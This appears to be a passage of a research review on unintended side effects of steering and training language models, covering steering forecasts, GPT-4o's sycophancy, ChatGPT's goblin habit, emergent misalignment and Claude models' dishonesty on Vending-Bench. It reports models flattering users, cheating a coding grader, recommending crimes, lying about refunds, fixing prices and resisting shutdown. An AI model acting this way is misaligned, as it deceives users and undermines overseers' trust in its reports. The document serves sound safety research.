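Ong and colleagues mapped the effects of steering more fully. They listed 67 behaviours, from adding examples to refusing risky requests, and steered three open models with roughly 4, 12 and 7 billion weights (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each direction, they generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, which came to about 128,000 texts per model across all directions. Another language model rated every text on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a line to show how each rating changed with the strength of steering.

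In each model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Steering one of these behaviours also significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. A typical significant side effect changed a behaviour's rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects weren't just the result of disturbing the activations.

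### Why similar directions are a poor guide

An engineer might expect two behaviours to affect each other if their directions are similar. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is symmetric, so comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A.

The side effects often aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity of the two directions can't correctly predict the sign of both effects, and neither can any other symmetric measure, because its value is the same whichever direction is added. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

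Across all pairs, the best version of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in effects, and the best version differed between models. Engineers sometimes also check that a direction isn't similar to the refusal direction, to make sure steering won't weaken a model's safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusals.

Training can link behaviours in ways that the similarity between their directions doesn't capture. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a model on documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Steering the model toward the playful style then made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of its answers, though only at some layers and strengths. The same steering didn't have this effect on a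 model that hadn't seen the documents. When Hahm and colleagues removed the part of the playful direction that overlapped with the direction for discouraging friendships, the unwanted behaviour still appeared in up to 60% of answers.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

The side effects are numerous, but they tend to vary together. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each model. It runs from terse responses to elaborate ones with more initiative, examples and explanation. By a standard measure of how many independent patterns matter, the side effects had about five dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the data. However, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the main pattern.

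Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering the model at all:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses from the model. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later, and rate each response on all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour, fit a list of numbers r, called a probe, that estimates the rating from the later activations.
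3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. Multiply the steering direction v by W to estimate what the push will look like at the later layer. Then multiply the result by the probe, number by number, and add up. A positive total predicts an increase in the behaviour and a negative one a decrease.

This method can predict opposite effects when the steered and affected behaviours are swapped, because it uses a direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thoroughness has direction (1, 0) and probe (1, −1), and uncertainty disclosure has direction (0.6, 0.8) and probe (0.5, 1). If the layers between the steering and the probe change nothing, steering toward thoroughness should change uncertainty disclosure by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering toward uncertainty disclosure should change thoroughness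 by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6 in both cases.

The forecast also depends on the matrix. If the layers in between halved the second number, the uncertainty direction would arrive as (0.6, 0.4), and the forecast for thoroughness would become +0.2.

To test the method, Ong and colleagues predicted how steering a new behaviour would affect the others, ranking them from the largest increase to the largest decrease. They ranked only the behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably, of which there were 37 to 46, depending on the model. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

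| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probes without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probes with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probes on activations after real steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The full method beat cosine similarity in all three models. Copying worked better still, but it requires the measurements that the forecast is meant to avoid. Using the real steered activations instead of W's estimates made little difference overall, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes.

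### How far the forecasts can be trusted

An engineer would probably look first at the largest side effects the method predicts. In the largest tenth of its predictions, the method got the direction of the change right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

This result is less impressive compared with the simple similarity check, which got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Similarity can do this well because opposite-signed pairs are a minority. It must get one of the two signs wrong in each of these pairs, but those errors are only 9% to 13% of the signs in pairs with significant effects both ways. The new method's ranking of all the effects is better evidence for it, as is its ability to cover behaviours that nobody has found a way to steer.

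The forecasts also predict the size of effects poorly. Some behaviours change easily whichever direction an engineer adds, so a behaviour's average response to other directions identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. The top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the largest measured effects, so an engineer who checked only those predictions would miss most of the largest side effects. For the large effects that were included, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in at least 90% of cases.

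All three models are small by current standards, and the ratings come from a language model. A second model from another family largely agreed with the ratings on a subset. One of the researchers also rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, and only four of the behaviours met the agreement standard set in advance. The list of behaviours is another limit, because engineers can add a probe for a new behaviour only after someone thinks of it, just as someone has to think of an input before testing an edited model on it.

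Even so, the forecasts do better than chance without explaining the mechanism. W approximates several layers of attention and MLPs with one matrix fitted to ordinary text, and it doesn't identify which units transmit the effect of the added direction or why thoroughness and uncertainty are linked. Sailors used tide tables compiled from past observations long before anyone could explain the tides. Such predictions could help an engineer decide what to test, but it is hard to tell from them when the pattern will fail. They also require knowing the direction before adding it, whereas in fine-tuning nobody knows exactly how the weights will change until after training.

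## Two ChatGPT updates with unintended effects

OpenAI has twice published an account of how training changed ChatGPT in a way the company did not intend. In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, began flattering its users. From late 2025, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI attributed both changes mainly to reward signals.

### How reward weights pick a winner

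OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives each reward signal or the formula that combines the scores. A simple method is to multiply each score by its weight and add the results. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and there are two signals, a main reward and an estimate of how users will rate the answer. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Answer | Main reward | User ratings | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
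|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The four scores stay the same, but the flattering answer wins under the second set of weights. It starts to win once the weight on user ratings passes 2/7, or about 0.29. An engineer could raise that weight from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.28, and the frank answer would still win.

Two changes can also cross that point together when neither would alone. Under the first weights, the frank answer leads by 0.13. If two adjustments to training each shifted the gap by 0.08 in favour of the flattering answer, either one alone would leave the frank answer ahead by 0.05, but both together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.03.

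A higher total makes an answer more common without making it certain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reward training that also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. After such training, the probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β sets how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose β is 10 and the model starts out giving the two answers equally often. With the first set of reward weights, the flattering answer's share falls from 50% to 21%, and with the second it rises to 69%. If the flattering answer had started at 1%, the second set would raise it only to about 2.2%. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero.

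Shapira and colleagues also checked whether real reward models score agreement more highly than correction. They took questions in which the user stated or implied a mistaken belief, collected 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answer agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

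An engineer can therefore predict the direction of this side effect before training by scoring both kinds of answer and comparing the averages. But someone has to think of the side effect first, as with the probes for steering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. To make an update, its engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate that model. The April update included new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change "had looked beneficial individually".

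In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, written for The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The company then tested these on some of its users. A version that staff called HH did best, as users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day.

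The combined model also did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including most of those for behaviour. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The people who talked to the model before launch were less happy with it. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, some staff had identified the side effect before release, but by using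 the finished model rather than by predicting it from the changes to training.

OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

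The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It seems to have kept that promise. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the model's planned release in September 2026. The model had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting. This time OpenAI acted on the side effects before release, but it still had to build the model to find them.

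### How firm the diagnosis was

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. Its 29 April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer post of 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

The longer post described a mechanism much like the one in the table. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". But it called this an "early assessment", and wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler account in November, writing that OpenAI's teams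 had "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

That explanation may well be right, but none of these accounts describes the experiment that would settle the question. Engineers would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the flattery went away. The rollback doesn't settle the question because it reversed all the changes at once.

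Some evidence also suggests that the thumbs signal wasn't the only cause. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT that way, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If the April update introduced the thumbs signal, something else must have made GG flatter people a month earlier. Ordinary preference data is a plausible cause, given how often Shapira and colleagues found reward models favouring agreement. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, as with the thumbs buttons, but they haven't tested this.

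### The same adjustment with published weights

Meta ran something close to the missing experiment on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 model identically except for one reward weight. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The third weight, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, applied to the estimated chance that a user would react to a message with a heart. Meta then tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

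| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are smaller than they look, because users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The result in the last column was unexpected. When trained with the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

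The researchers could explain this afterwards from their data. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The model had become more likely to write the sort of message that gets hearts, whether or not the conversation was over.

Han and colleagues were very good at predicting what they meant to change. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from their heart-predicting model had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users went on to give. But they could not have spotted the goodbyes from that score, because a farewell raised it. They found the habit by reading responses, and they write that this method "is not scalable" and can miss finer changes. Their comparison does show that the extra reward caused the goodbyes, while OpenAI's account of GPT-4o doesn't support a similar conclusion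 about cause.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins took months to become obvious, whereas the flattery had been obvious within a weekend. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

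GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and a second analysis covered where the words occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had just picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

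The Nerdy system prompt explained some of this, since it called for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. But mentions of goblins had been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was encouraging them. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

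This still didn't explain the other third of the goblins, which appeared without the Nerdy prompt even though the reward applied only when it was present. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use made-up figures, if goblins went from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

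That is probably the best explanation of the parallel rise, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. Anything else in training that made goblins more likely everywhere would also have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished between these explanations, as Meta's three versions did for hearts, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

OpenAI also describes a way the habit could reinforce itself. The reward makes the model mention goblins more often, and engineers reuse some of those responses as fine-tuning examples. The model then learns the word from the examples, without needing the reward, and mentions goblins even more in the next round of responses. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but found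 that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblin mentions and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it launched without a Nerdy personality.

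Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* adds that the line appeared twice in the prompt and became public on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it. The instruction does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without it.

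### Reproducing the spread in smaller models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit of this kind, trained under one prompt, also appears under others. They fine-tuned two open models, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, on answers that mentioned goblins, always under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested each model under the other prompts.

How far the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When the larger model learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under others. When it learned the habit under some more distinctive prompts, it mostly mentioned goblins only under those prompts. The researchers could partly predict this before any fine-tuning by measuring how much each prompt changed the model's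 activations compared with no added system prompt. Across goblins and three other behaviours, larger changes correlated with habits that were more confined to the training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger.

By that rule, goblin mentions should have stayed mostly within responses given under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, a model that learned the habit under a prompt for a playful mentor mentioned goblins about 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. OpenAI's feedback loop might explain why the habit spread more widely in ChatGPT. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins first with no system prompt and then under distinctive ones, the average gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Reusing goblin-filled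 responses as general fine-tuning data could have had a similar effect, though OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied those examples.

Zhao and colleagues also examined the models' internals, which OpenAI's account doesn't cover. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time. When the habit was confined to its training prompt, replacing the activations at that prompt's tokens removed much of it. When the habit had spread, the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply mattered more. Those tokens are the same under every system prompt, which may be how the habit spreads between prompts.

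These models learned from written examples rather than rewards, so the match with ChatGPT is loose. In another experiment, which did use rewards, Zhao and colleagues had the smaller model practise coding problems under a programming prompt, with a grader it could cheat. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing how the model responds when it has no system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. An engineer could use this penalty without anticipating that way of cheating or knowing which weights would have produced it.

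### What the two explanations leave out

Both of OpenAI's explanations deal with what Søgaard calls training opacity. OpenAI identified the data or rewards that probably produced the behaviour, but no unit, layer or direction in the activations. Someone who fully accepts the goblin explanation still can't say what GPT-5.4 computes differently from an earlier model when it reads a question about databases and writes "goblin". OpenAI also worked out each explanation after the first release that showed the problem, so it couldn't use the explanation to prevent that release.

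The goblin explanation also doesn't cover why a reward for the Nerdy style favoured creature words, or where the first goblins came from. The parts of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures, and a reward for playfulness could equally have favoured puns. The formula from Shapira and colleagues shows that a reward can only strengthen something the model already does sometimes, so the first goblins must have come from something other than this reward. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1.

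An engineer who wants to remove the goblins can reasonably reply that none of this matters much. Once OpenAI knew which reward favoured creatures, it could delete that reward without knowing where the preference came from. Similarly, a London parish removed the handle from a contaminated water pump in 1854, decades before doctors agreed that a bacterium causes cholera. Rolling back GPT-4o required even less understanding, because restoring the old weights removes the update's effects whatever their cause.

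The reply works best when the cause is one thing that engineers can remove. OpenAI had no goblin-free version of GPT-5.5 to go back to, and by then the habit was in the fine-tuning data as well as the reward. Filtering that data required a list of words, which included raccoons and pigeons only because someone had looked for them. If the Nerdy reward also favoured a habit that a word search couldn't detect, such as a particular way of setting up a joke, the filter would have missed it. OpenAI's account gives no figures from a model trained after the repair, so it doesn't show how well the filter worked, even on goblins.

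## Fine-tuning on narrow data and predicting its side effects

OpenAI had rewarded ChatGPT's goblin habit, although the goblins also appeared where nobody wanted them. Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour that the training data doesn't contain. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that an attacker could exploit. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

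*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) explains that the result was so surprising because people would describe the training task as something like "producing insecure code" and the resulting behaviour as "being generally evil", and nothing in the first description suggests the second. An engineer might have expected the model to write more insecure code and perhaps to answer other technical questions less well.

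### Ruling out simpler causes

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the wrong answers caused the misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave every copy the same 44 test questions. All the sets of wrong answers produced misaligned models and none of the correct sets did, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the subject matter caused the misalignment. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

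Losing the safety training that taught GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests can't be the main cause of the broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had this training. Before fine-tuning, its misalignment score was 7%, which came from a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model became.

The rate of harmful answers varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent. Li and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on bad medical advice and got a rate of 4.5%. Misalignment also depends on the proportion of bad examples in the training data. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but when it was trained on code, 75%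 of the examples had to be bad.

A single rate can also be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. A low overall rate sometimes hid a large shift in one behaviour.

### The persona explanation

A language model learns from text about all kinds of characters, and Wang and colleagues think it forms internal representations of some of them, which they call personas. Suppose that strengthening one of these, a malicious adviser, makes all 6,000 wrong answers a little more likely. The gradient will favour that change because it lowers the error across the whole dataset. If the dataset has no good answers to ordinary questions, it has no examples to counteract the persona's effect on the model's answers to those questions.

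To look for such personas, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Anthropic had used to find its Golden Gate Bridge feature. They compared the activation of its 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, an example of model diffing. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 features whose activation had increased and kept the ten that changed misalignment most.

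The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Its average activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison.

These results are partly built into the method, because the researchers had selected features that became more active in misaligned models and affected misalignment when steered. Cases they hadn't used for the selection provide better evidence. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% for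 misalignment on those questions.

The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers took this as a sign that training was drawing on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona, but a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of the mechanism.

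The toxic persona feature doesn't account for everything the fine-tuned models did. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. Models trained on different wrong answers had different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited.

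### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that the evil behaviour fine-tuning can cause is strongest on prompts the original model represents much like the training data. They reject the idea that fine-tuning turns a model into a generally evil character. To test their claim, they averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far its activations on each of 822 test prompts were from that average. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

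Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so answers were generally less evil the further a prompt was from the training data. For the original models it was only −0.07. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though the pattern also held at many other layers.

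This account explains some results that would be odd if every dataset strengthened the same persona. Changing a dataset's format while keeping its content, for example rewriting medical advice as code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The internal changes also differed between datasets. Li and colleagues computed a direction for misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice and another in a copy trained on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

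They also told the original models to act evil and found no consistent relationship between evilness and distance. They consider this a rebuttal of the persona explanation. The result counts against a complete switch to one evil character, but Wang and colleagues had already found several personas whose mixture depended on the data. The two accounts also address different questions. Distance helps predict which prompts will bring out bad behaviour, but it doesn't explain why learning to write insecure code should make a model malicious on those prompts and not just careless.

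Distance also fails as a predictor when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Adding one or two random tokens to the end of a question could change the average evilness of the answers by more than 50 points. Li and colleagues found a direction that predicted these changes moderately well, but to compute it they needed ratings from the fine-tuned model, which an engineer deciding whether to use a dataset wouldn't have yet.

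In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick recovery, in which 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%. That recovery may not have the same cause, since 140 examples of correct health advice, a very different kind of text, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

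### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

The experiments on emergent misalignment used deliberately wrong data. Anthropic found a less obvious case in a released model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it had trained in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents (other AI systems that try to cheat the model). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so the company left it out of Opus 4.8.

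The brief account of how Anthropic noticed the problem says that the company monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment, but not when it made the discovery or what evidence linked the dishonesty to this training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's standard procedure, which includes experiments such as training with and without a suspected environment. The system card doesn't report such a comparison for the business training.

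The closest thing to a public comparison is Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs, which created the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these, Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often.

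Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, finishing with $5,787 to its predecessor's $7,971 at the "High" effort setting. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated less well. The gap was far larger at the "Max" setting, where Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937, but Andon Labs suspects a separate cause. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at that setting, so it had to condense its memory more often and may have forgotten things.

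Successive models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the business training. Andon Labs also saw the deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't say whether those models had similar training. If they didn't, something else must have contributed.

Removing the training may also have had a side effect. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, suggests that practice with adversarial agents had been protecting Opus 4.7. This guess is plausible, and Anthropic links the removal to the greater weakness against scammers.

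Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was working on training to improve business skills without encouraging dishonesty. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model "a step back toward the earlier models". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 later set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182, but invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rivals. We can't tell from these results what in training was responsible, but honesty and profit evidently remained hard to combine.

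### Guessing the side effect from the data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people can read training data and predict side effects like the dishonesty that followed from Anthropic's business data. They assembled 6,575 small datasets, typically of about 150 questions and answers, that each make a model more likely to show one of eight target behaviours. These include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They found the datasets by automated search, favouring ordinary-looking data with effects that were hard to guess, so the collection can't show how common such effects are in practice.

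One dataset consists of answers to everyday questions unrelated to distress. A model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asked them to guess which of the eight behaviours each would induce. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 guesses from 21 researchers. Many datasets induced several of the behaviours, so the main score counts a guess as correct if it names any of them. By that measure, a random guess would be right half the time. A stricter score counts a guess as correct only if it names the behaviour the search was targeting.

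| Who guessed | Any induced behaviour | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance, although they typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset and could read all of it. They were right more often when they felt confident, so they had some sense of when they were guessing.

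The language model's 57% on the stricter measure is better evidence than its 86% on the looser one that it was picking up something specific in the data. When it missed the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the 64 datasets induced. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored about 67% on the looser measure and beaten the researchers. On the stricter measure, the model scored far above both chance and the researchers' 21%.

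Choosing from eight options is also easier than an engineer's task, because the list includes the right answer. In a separate test on the whole collection, Ye and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to name four likely side effects of each dataset without giving it a list. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the target behaviour.

Predicting side effects from the data alone is at least a reasonable aim. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other models on them. In 72% of cases, the target behaviour became more common in all five. But the effects that were hardest to guess from the data carried over to other models less often, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

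### Simulating fine-tuning by steering

In *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to predict side effects without guessing them from the text. They run the original model on the training examples, record the activations at each example's last token and average them at every layer. They then steer the model with these averages while asking it test questions. The steering direction therefore comes from the training data rather than from a contrast between two behaviours. If the steered model starts to prefer pandas, they predict that fine-tuning on the data will have the same effect.

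They tested it on datasets that increase a model's preference for a particular animal, place or person without mentioning it. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, named that animal, place or person.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
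| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but almost none of the change. For New York City, it predicted an increase, but the preference fell sharply. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York City, to 0.8%, so the drop probably had little to do with the content of the special dataset. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name the panda, but 63.4% did after fine-tuning.

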